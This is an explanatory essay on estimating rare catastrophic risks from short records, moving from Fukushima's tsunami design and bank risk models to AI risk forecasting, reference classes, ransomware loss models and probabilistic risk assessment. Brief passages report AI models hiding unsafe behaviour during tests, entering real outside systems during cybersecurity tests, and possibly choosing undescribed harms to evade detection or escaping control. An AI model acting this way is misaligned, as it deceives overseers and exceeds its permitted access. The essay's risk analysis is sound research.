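A serious objection to all of these methods is that someone can always imagine a larger wave or a worse crash, and a designer who had to allow for every conceivable event could never build anything. Each method therefore limits how extreme an event it considers, though often with little explanation of the limit.

| Method | Where it stops | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
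| Margin on the past maximum | When the regulator considers the margin sufficient | Any much larger event, if the tail is fat |
| Tsunami sand | The oldest layer that survives | Tsunamis that left no sand |
| Probabilistic analysis | A chosen yearly probability | Earthquakes on none of the branches |
| Stressed VaR and expected shortfall | The worst past year for today's holdings | A crisis of a new kind |
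| Reverse stress test | The bank's failure | Causes that managers reject or never consider |
| Counterfactual analysis | Plausible changes to a real event | Disasters without a precursor |

A yearly probability is the clearest stopping point because it lets people compare different dangers and debate the limit openly. But it is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, which is partly why the British nuclear regulator goes no further than 1 in 10,000 a year. Physical limits, such as the length of a plate boundary, can rule out some events, but they often still allow earthquakes larger than anyone can afford to build a wall against.

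It helps to plan for different sizes of tsunami for different purposes. Japan's transport ministry asks for harbour walls that can hold back a chosen design tsunami and will not collapse easily in a larger one. To save lives, it plans for the largest class of tsunami and relies on several kinds of protection, including evacuation. After 2011, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers recommended separate preparations for tsunamis larger than the design tsunami. At a nuclear plant, these include watertight openings and backup power that still works if the site floods.

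This makes the exact stopping point less important. An extra 5 metres of seawall helps only if the wave would have topped the original wall by less than 5 metres, but an owner can see that watertight doors and a generator on a hill are worth having without knowing the height of the largest possible tsunami.

The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers went further and proposed that designers tell the public beforehand how likely an event is to exceed the design, and get the public's agreement to that risk. Designers would have to explain what a limit means for the whole industry as well as for one site. If 50 plants meet the 1 in 10,000 standard and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them faces an event larger than it was designed for in 40 years is about 18%.

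## Does the lesson carry over to AI?

Most of these methods start from something that has happened, such as a layer of sand, a past crisis or a near miss. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophic loss, so there is no worst case on record to which anyone could add a margin. The argument that Fukushima and the bank losses are still a warning about AI goes roughly like this:

- A record much shorter than an event's return period is weak evidence about how often the event happens.
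- TEPCO and the banks treated such records as strong evidence, and then suffered events far beyond anything in them.
- The record of AI in wide use is shorter still, and the systems change every year.
- The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, set out a formal version. They start from a model that insurers use, in which total losses up to time t are

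X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. For AI, N is still zero, which leaves no values of Z to fit a curve to. Carpenter and his colleagues add that the distribution of losses may change over time, so that the worst possible loss keeps getting worse. They describe this as one form of Taleb's Lucretius problem.

### Four years without a catastrophe

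People have used AI chatbots widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the record covers about four years. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴. That chance is 5% when p is about 53%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only yearly probabilities above 53%. (The rule of three is too crude for so few years and would give 75%.)

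The 53% is the highest risk the evidence cannot exclude, rather than an estimate of the risk. Someone who has lived in a house for four years without a meteorite hitting it would get the same figure from that record, but has excellent reasons from other evidence to think the true risk is tiny.

Four years without a catastrophe still provide some evidence about the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% each year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been only 6%, so predictions of almost immediate disaster have done badly. The record is much less useful for telling lower rates apart. Someone who in 2022 thought 1% and 10% a year equally likely should now be only 59% confident in the lower figure.

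The record can also be counted in conversations with chatbots instead of years. If each conversation carried its own small, independent risk of disaster, the number so far would rule out all but a tiny risk per conversation. But the coming year will bring a huge number of conversations too. If people use AI as much next year as in the past four years together, the record is consistent with up to a 95% chance of a catastrophe next year. A large number of conversations is good evidence about harms that a single answer could cause, but poor evidence about harms that depend on abilities no system has had until now.

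AI's record is shorter than the 400 years of earthquakes TEPCO had, but not clearly shorter than the roughly three years of prices that the large American banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used on average. The banks chose a short window and could have looked further back, which nobody can do for AI.

Even the four years overstate the amount of relevant data, because the chatbots of 2022 could do far less than current systems. A planner who counted only the past year would have a more relevant record, but could not use it to rule out yearly probabilities of up to 95%. Research on biological weapons shows how quickly reassuring results can go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which access to a language model made little difference to teams playing attackers planning a biological attack. *Dimensional Characterization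 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites another early review that found no significant added danger from public models, but also a later study that found recent models could give motivated attackers significant guidance. The early results may well have been correct about the models of their time.

### How much the two failures prove

TEPCO's designers treated a lack of data as support for their 3.1-metre tsunami height, and banks' VaR models used no data from before their windows began. But by 2008 TEPCO had its own calculation of 15.7 metres, and UBS's auditors had warned it before the crisis. Both organisations had better evidence than the historical record and failed to act on it in time. So the lesson for AI may be as much about how companies respond to unwelcome evidence as about statistics.

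Two failures also can't show how often reliance on records fails, since people study these cases because they failed. Hardly anyone investigates a seawall that was high enough. By Wilks's formula, even a plant built to withstand exactly the highest wave in a 400-year record would very probably run for 40 years without facing a higher one. Someone arguing the opposite could choose from the many inventions that people feared but that never caused the predicted disaster.

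The argument does not depend on the tsunami and Value at Risk cases, because arithmetic alone shows that a short record is weak evidence. The cases add evidence that competent organisations make this mistake even when the stakes are very high. The argument removes one reason to think AI is safe, but it does not give a reason to think AI is dangerous, because four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of 10% and with one of 1 in a billion.

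### How AI differs from tsunamis and trading losses

TEPCO could have looked at sand deposits and the movement of tectonic plates, and banks could have looked at the crashes of 1720 and 1987. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use asteroids to show how much such evidence can help. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find no set of similar past events and no reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system.

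Chin, who is more worried about AI, makes the related point that people who argue a superintelligent system could suddenly escape human control typically leave out the physical steps that would lead to disaster. They hold that disaster is the default result of building such a system. The steps are easier to trace in an attack by people who use AI to help make a biological weapon.

Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the possible events. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. Some AI catastrophes may be ones nobody has imagined, so nobody can assign them a probability. TEPCO's contractor had a smaller version of this problem in 2004, when none of the branches in its analysis included the earthquake that later occurred.

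Without an agreed mechanism, informed people disagree enormously. The seismologists polled about the trench off Fukushima in 2004 split 0.6 to 0.4 on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who held opposing views of AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

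Other differences make the AI record less worrying. Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw an AI model when they see it misbehave, whereas nobody can redesign an earthquake fault. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If developers correct flaws faster than new ones appear, estimates of future risk based on past failures will be too high.

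This can work only for flaws that developers notice before the damage is serious. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a good result could itself be a sign of deception. Seismologists don't have to worry that a fault will behave differently while they are measuring it. Navaie also points out that aviation engineers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have accident rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. Researchers who try to keep AI systems' aims acceptable to people have none of these.

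Years without a disaster can also increase the risk, because companies may start to trust AI with more important work, much as banks with a low VaR took larger positions. A later failure would then do more damage.

### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster with no record of AI catastrophes can instead use a *reference class*, a group of past cases that seem similar enough to supply a starting probability. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table shows weighted averages over 50 years.

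| Past cases | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | Biological causes of extinction may not resemble AI |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | The result depends on the starting assumption |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike a hostile AI |
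| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% | The incidents so far are vastly smaller |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | AI could pursue goals, unlike an asteroid |

Depending on how one combines these classes, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%.

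The estimate for inventions varies tenfold depending entirely on how finely one divides the same history. None of those inventions has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from applying the Jeffreys prior to a record with no extinctions, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) for n inventions. Freitas-Groff counted both broad categories of invention and individual inventions, and got results from 0.6% to 6.3%, which correspond to about 81 inventions and about seven.

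Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no forecast has a perfect reference class and that AI forecasts differ from others in degree. But by their account, estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data used, while Freitas-Groff's highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest.

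Critics call this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. For instance, an analyst who thinks humanity's effect on other animals is the best guide should be more worried. That seems a fair defence of reference classes for examining opinions, but a planner who needs a probability still has to choose among comparisons whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

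### When nobody is left to keep the record

People who look back at history will always find that their own species has survived. Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how this can mislead them. Suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a huge catastrophe, and intelligent observers later appear on every planet that escapes but on only 10% of those that don't. Observers will appear on about 500 undisturbed planets and 50 damaged ones. If they estimate the chance of a catastrophe from their own histories, they will put it at about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and observers still appear afterwards with probability Q, the estimate is too low by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

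Philosophers call this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raised the same problem for cosmic disasters and for the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They avoided it by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. This method can't be used for AI because nobody has a comparable sample of worlds that have built it.

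Critics reply that survival is still evidence, even for someone who could not have observed anything else. Suppose a parachute comes from one of two batches. One in six parachutes fails in the first batch, and five in six fail in the second. A jumper who thinks the batches equally likely and then lands safely should be 83% confident that the parachute came from the safer one. Whether this reasoning extends to the survival of a species depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

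The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. As in the example of the jumper, people existed before the risk began, which favours the critics. If the defenders of the anthropic shadow are right anyway, four years of weak evidence about extinction become weaker still. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so the shadow hardly affects the evidence about catastrophes short of extinction.

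### Near misses

AI does have a record of *precursors*, events that show part of a path to catastrophic loss without causing it. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents resemble the flooding of the pumps at Kalpakkam in 2004. They show that a model can act on real systems outside the setting its developers intended, but not that the later steps to a catastrophe would follow. An analyst using Woo's method could ask what would have happened if the models had been more capable, or if the systems had belonged to a hospital or a power company.

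In an earlier precursor, an AI model called MegaSyn produced designs for a range of toxic compounds, including a known nerve agent, according to a 2022 report cited by Carpenter and colleagues. To cause harm, someone would still have had to make and release one of the compounds.

Turning near misses into a probability requires knowing how many occurred and how likely each was to become a catastrophe, and nobody knows either number. With ten near misses in a year, the yearly risk is about 10% if each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, but 0.1% if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Outsiders learn only of the incidents that developers detect and report, so more testing would raise the count even if the danger stayed the same.

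Chin pairs each of six dangers with a historical precedent from outside AI. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and American shares briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value. These events are good evidence that such harms are possible, but modern AI probably played no part in them, so they cannot show how much AI adds to the risk.

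### Errors about progress and errors about harm

Forecasters' track records might show whose judgement to trust if past events can't settle the question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

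Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. But the participants expected far too much progress on cheap hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

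Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen. Success on those questions is no evidence that the rules are good for estimating the probability of rare events, because anyone who always predicts that a 1,000-year event won't happen will be right in 99.7% of three-year periods.

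Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason why even a much longer track record might not help. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that they never go below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores higher. If they answer the same questions, this should fall to very roughly 100,000, which is still thousands of times more than the tournament has scored.

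More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

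Todd's explanation for some of his errors resembles the banks' problem with windows. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. Using the older data made his estimates worse because the pace of progress had changed.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A result of 3.1 hours appeared in May, while the survey was still open.

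Not all forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own unusually fast scenario, and later raised that figure to 75%.

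These errors all concern what AI can do, and forecasters who made them may still be right about its effects. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now. Underestimating progress is therefore only indirect evidence of underestimating harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, makes it possible to estimate how much the first kind of error affects the second. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress 25% likely would put the overall risk at 2%. Correcting the chance of rapid progress to 75% would double the risk to 4%. That change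 is significant, but small compared with the disagreement between the concerned and sceptical groups.

Most of the uncertainty is in the 1% and the 5%, which have no track record. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models' median for 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' overall 2%, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. According to the institute, the best models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, but that comparison also comes from questions with known answers.

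Smaller disasters should provide a test sooner. The same panel of experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, it has a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 15% chance by then, or about 3% a year. So even if the experts are right, there will probably be no such event by 2031, and its absence would be only slight evidence against them.

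## Estimating AI risk without recorded catastrophes

To estimate the risk of a large AI disaster without waiting for one to happen, analysts break a possible disaster into steps for which some evidence already exists. For example, AI has not yet caused a catastrophic cyberattack, but police and security firms know roughly how many criminal groups attack companies and how often they succeed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two parts. Analysts first build a scenario that leads from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

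AI companies already test what their systems can do, and add safeguards when a system passes a set level of ability. Touzet and her colleagues point out that these test results are only an input to an estimate of risk. They can indicate whether an AI system is able to break into a computer, but not how many people would use it for that, which targets they would choose, or how much damage they would do.

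### A ransomware model, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI could help hackers. One of them is about *ransomware*, software that encrypts a company's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The victims in this model are companies with 75 to 250 employees, and the criminals also steal data and threaten to publish it. The model multiplies four factors:

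expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first task is to estimate these factors for a baseline in which AI gives criminals no real help. No one publishes a count of the attackers, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number in stages, starting with *affiliates*, criminals who rent ransomware from its developers.

| Stage | Assumption | Number left |
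|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | Three large services with 150 each and five smaller ones with 50 each | 700 |
| Professional groups of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Groups that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Groups that both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Groups that get in through flaws in public-facing software | 29% | About 10 |

With lower and higher percentages, the same calculation gave 1 and 40 attackers, which they used as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

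To estimate the number of attempts, they considered how much work a group of ten could do. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after about a day and that the others take five or ten days of someone's time. After allowing for delays, this came to about 150 attempts a year. A calculation from past attacks gave 350. They chose 200 as the most likely figure, with a range from 75 to 500.

Ten attackers making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year, but the average should be higher because both ranges extend much further above these figures than below them. The model uses a *PERT distribution*, which is defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If the ends of each range are treated as the lowest and highest values, the means are 13.5 attackers and 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attempts a year if the two factors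 are independent.

Invented figures can illustrate the other two factors. The model describes an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 types of step, and assumes that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success if the one before it worked. The whole attack then has a 0.7^10, or 2.8%, chance of success, so 2,000 attempts lead to about 56 successful attacks. That is between five and six per attacker, within the range of three to six a year estimated from the court cases and other records. If each successful attack costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is $56 million a year.

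If AI then raises the chance of success at each step from 70% to 80%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 10.7% and the expected loss almost quadruples, to $215 million.

Because every factor is uncertain, a *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a value for each from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a range for the average yearly loss, which is easy to mistake for the range of losses in individual years. The 95th percentile is a high estimate of the average, so it is a poor guide to how bad the worst year in 20 would be.

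This model relies on past events in several places. The low, middle and high counts of attackers all start from the same 700 affiliates, so the range doesn't account for any error in that number. The estimate of 150 attempts a year is based on the working hours of human criminals, a limit that AI might remove. Murray and colleagues also preferred scenarios that had been common in the past. They acknowledge that their method has trouble with attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. TEPCO's method had the same problem with large earthquakes off Fukushima.

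The worst underestimate could be in the damage per attack. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spreads out of control and costs $10 billion. This adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, which doubles the expected yearly loss. But with 56 successful attacks a year, one like this would happen only about once in 177 years, and three years of data would have less than a 2% chance of including one. An expert who estimates average damage from known attacks would almost certainly leave it out. Murray and colleagues think damage probably has a fat tail, and recommend estimating the tail separately in future models.

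The PERT distribution makes this worse because it has a maximum value, above which the model treats every outcome as impossible. The distribution was chosen partly to exclude unrealistic estimates, but it also limits the number of attackers and the damage they do to a maximum that depends on what the estimators considered plausible.

### Asking experts how much AI adds

Records of past attacks can't show how a more capable AI would change the four factors, so Murray and colleagues used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from specialists. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

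The experts considered AI systems of different abilities, each defined by the hardest task it could complete in one of two hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws. The best AI systems of autumn 2025 could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The experts also had to consider an AI that could complete all of them.

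For each factor and level of ability, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised their estimates privately. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of ability, so it required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

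They agreed fairly well about probabilities, but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. The disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some of this is unavoidable because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't exceed 100%.

Experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. They tended only weakly to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to adjust.

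How analysts combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave all four factors unchanged, and another thinks it will triple each of them. Averaging their estimates for each factor doubles each one, so total losses rise by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. Calculating each expert's total first gives factors of 1 and 81, which average 41. Murray and colleagues used the second approach. Each run of their simulation uses only one expert's estimates, so the results allow for the possibility that the most worried expert is right about every factor.

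Because experts are scarce and the procedure takes weeks, the team used human estimates of AI's effect for only one of the nine models. For all nine, they also asked a language model to answer as five invented experts. In the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

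At the level of AI available in late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, one about espionage and one about ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the model had also replaced some of the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. For example, if the most likely value is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, the mean of the PERT distribution is 23.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the mean to 10, even though the most likely value is the same. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from removing the upper tail, as happened when banks estimated risk from a calm period.

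Experts' judgement comes partly from the attacks they have seen, and a language model's comes from texts written in the past. Murray and colleagues add that reviewers who are shown a finished baseline may stay too close to it, much as the subjects who watched the wheel of fortune stayed close to its number. A wide range of opinion is not enough protection. The seismologists polled in 2004 disagreed about whether a magnitude 8 earthquake could happen off Fukushima, but the poll did not ask about a magnitude 9.

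### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying separate probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, which is unlikely when the same AI helps with all of them. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being good at hacking. Each step of an attack has a 90% chance of success if the AI is good at hacking and a 10% chance if it is bad. An analyst who doesn't know which it is would correctly give each step a 50% chance. The table shows what happens when the analyst multiplies these probabilities as if the steps were independent.

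| Steps in the attack | Chance if steps were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

For ten steps, the assumption makes the attack look almost 180 times less likely than it is.

A *Bayesian network* avoids this by showing which events affect which others. The analyst draws an arrow from the AI's hacking ability to each step, and gives the chance of success at each step for an AI that is good at hacking and for one that is bad at it. The analyst can also update the network with evidence. If the first step succeeds, the chance that the AI is good at hacking rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 50% to 82%.

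The same error affects estimates of safety. If three safeguards fail independently, each 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a single weakness that disables all three, they fail together at least 5% of the time. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators.

The ransomware model is itself a simple Bayesian network. Its estimates for each step depend on the AI's test score and on the success of the previous step, so it includes some of the dependence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of Bayesian networks, with phishing as the case study. These networks would include defences as well as attacks and estimate whether a threat had crossed a threshold that should lead to an audit or a pause in deployment.

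Larger networks soon become hard to fill in. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2^10, or 1,024, separate probabilities. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders who keep responding to one another or banks' forced sales in a crisis.

Analysts still have to get the probabilities from past incidents or from experts, and dependence between events is especially hard to learn from a record without catastrophes. For example, the two layers of default insurance that investors traded in 2005 had moved together until everyone tried to sell at once. An analyst who leaves an arrow out of a network assumes that two events are independent, and one who leaves out an event in effect gives it a probability of zero. TEPCO's contractor made the second error when it left the joint rupture of several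 fault segments out of its logic tree.

### Bands in place of single figures

Since its early decades, the nuclear industry has also had few disasters from which to estimate risk. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large-scale use of *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Its engineers used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens as each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

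Reactor engineers know what parts a plant has and can test how often a valve sticks. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, because training produces a system whose inner workings they only partly understand. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a list of the system's characteristics, including its abilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors ask how each could cause harm, whether the system performs well or badly. They work forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to their possible causes.

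Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that this approach suggests for the likelihood of a scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessor puts the result in a band that covers a wide range of odds. A matrix then combines this band with a severity band to give one of ten risk levels. The severity bands range from marginal harm to global catastrophe.

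Probability bands are a reasonable response to poor data, but multiplying them produces a wider range. Suppose the capability almost certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that misuse leads to the harm is between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of harm is then between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold range from two tenfold bands. An assessor who puts the result in a single tenfold band has chosen part of that range and should explain the choice.

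Unlike a scale based on past losses, a severity scale that goes up to global catastrophe makes assessors consider outcomes larger than any on record. But they may still put a scenario in the lowest band just because they have never seen it happen. The list of characteristics should help assessors find dangers that a list of familiar attacks would leave out, but it may still be incomplete.

### Dark Speculation

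Carpenter and colleagues focus on dangers that nobody has listed. Their method, which they call *dark speculation*, borrows from a US government exercise for insurers that cover terrorism. In the 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate how much they would lose in a kind of attack that had never happened. In the scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and a light wind blows the caesium north-east.

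Carpenter and his colleagues want to do this repeatedly for AI. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with the losses from real events, publishes the result and writes another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, then spreads it on New York subway trains.

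The mathematical version extends the insurers' model described earlier by adding ordinary gains and losses:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t))

Here X falls when losses occur. The term αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is small random variation, and the Zs are again the losses from catastrophes. Dark speculation deals only with the catastrophes. If events of one kind happen λ times a year on average and each cause a loss of ξ, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, and the agency can add up the expected losses for all kinds of events.

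Suppose the agency has written two stories. The specialists estimate that the first has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, and that the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $300 billion. The expected losses are $200 million and $300 million a year, or $500 million in total. An analyst who counts only events that have already happened would estimate the expected loss at zero.

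The paper's main result is that an analyst who does not take part in the exercise, but notices each imagined danger with probability π, produces an estimate that is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each danger. With π at 20%, the shortfall in the example is $400 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also prove that this analyst's estimate has too little variance and that, if other people gradually notice the same dangers anyway, speculation helps most in the early rounds. The agency should stop when another round would cost more than it is expected to be worth.

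These proofs support the method less than they may seem to. The shortfall is measured against the specialists' own estimates, and the model assumes that nobody outside the exercise can do better and that the specialists' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If they overestimated the loss in every story tenfold, the analyst who ignored them could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

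The terrorism exercise is also a precedent for only half of their proposal, because insurers were asked only about losses, not probabilities. Estimating how often the Atlanta bomb would explode is much harder than estimating the losses. The chance of an attack at that corner at that hour is practically zero, so the specialists would have to decide which similar attacks the story represents. If two stories represent some of the same attacks, adding their expected losses counts the losses from those attacks twice.

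One of the proposal's better features is that the people who write the stories don't estimate their probabilities. A writer can describe the end of the world without believing it is likely, and the specialists can give it a tiny probability. But people can dismiss a good warning in the same way. TEPCO's engineers calculated a 15.7-metre flood and thought it unrealistic. Insurance specialists are used to working from past claims, so they might also dismiss a story with no claims behind it.

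Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the writers may also stay close to disasters they have heard of. They add that an AI system trying to avoid detection, unlike an earthquake, could choose a kind of harm that nobody had described, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

### Missing scenarios and missing outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop in which 22 experts discussed how to make such estimates trustworthy. One of the most serious problems they identified is that any model includes only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so its total may be only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound of 3% a year would show that a system exceeds a 2% limit, but a lower bound of 0.5% wouldn't show that the system is within the limit, which a developer would need to prove to release it.

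No agreed test exists for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even for cyberattacks, which have good catalogues of methods, and is worse for loss of control over AI, which has no close precedent. Chin notes that a list of attack steps may also be inadequate because, in complex systems, small faults that are harmless separately can combine to cause a disaster. Such combinations would be hard to represent in a model that follows one chain of events at a time.

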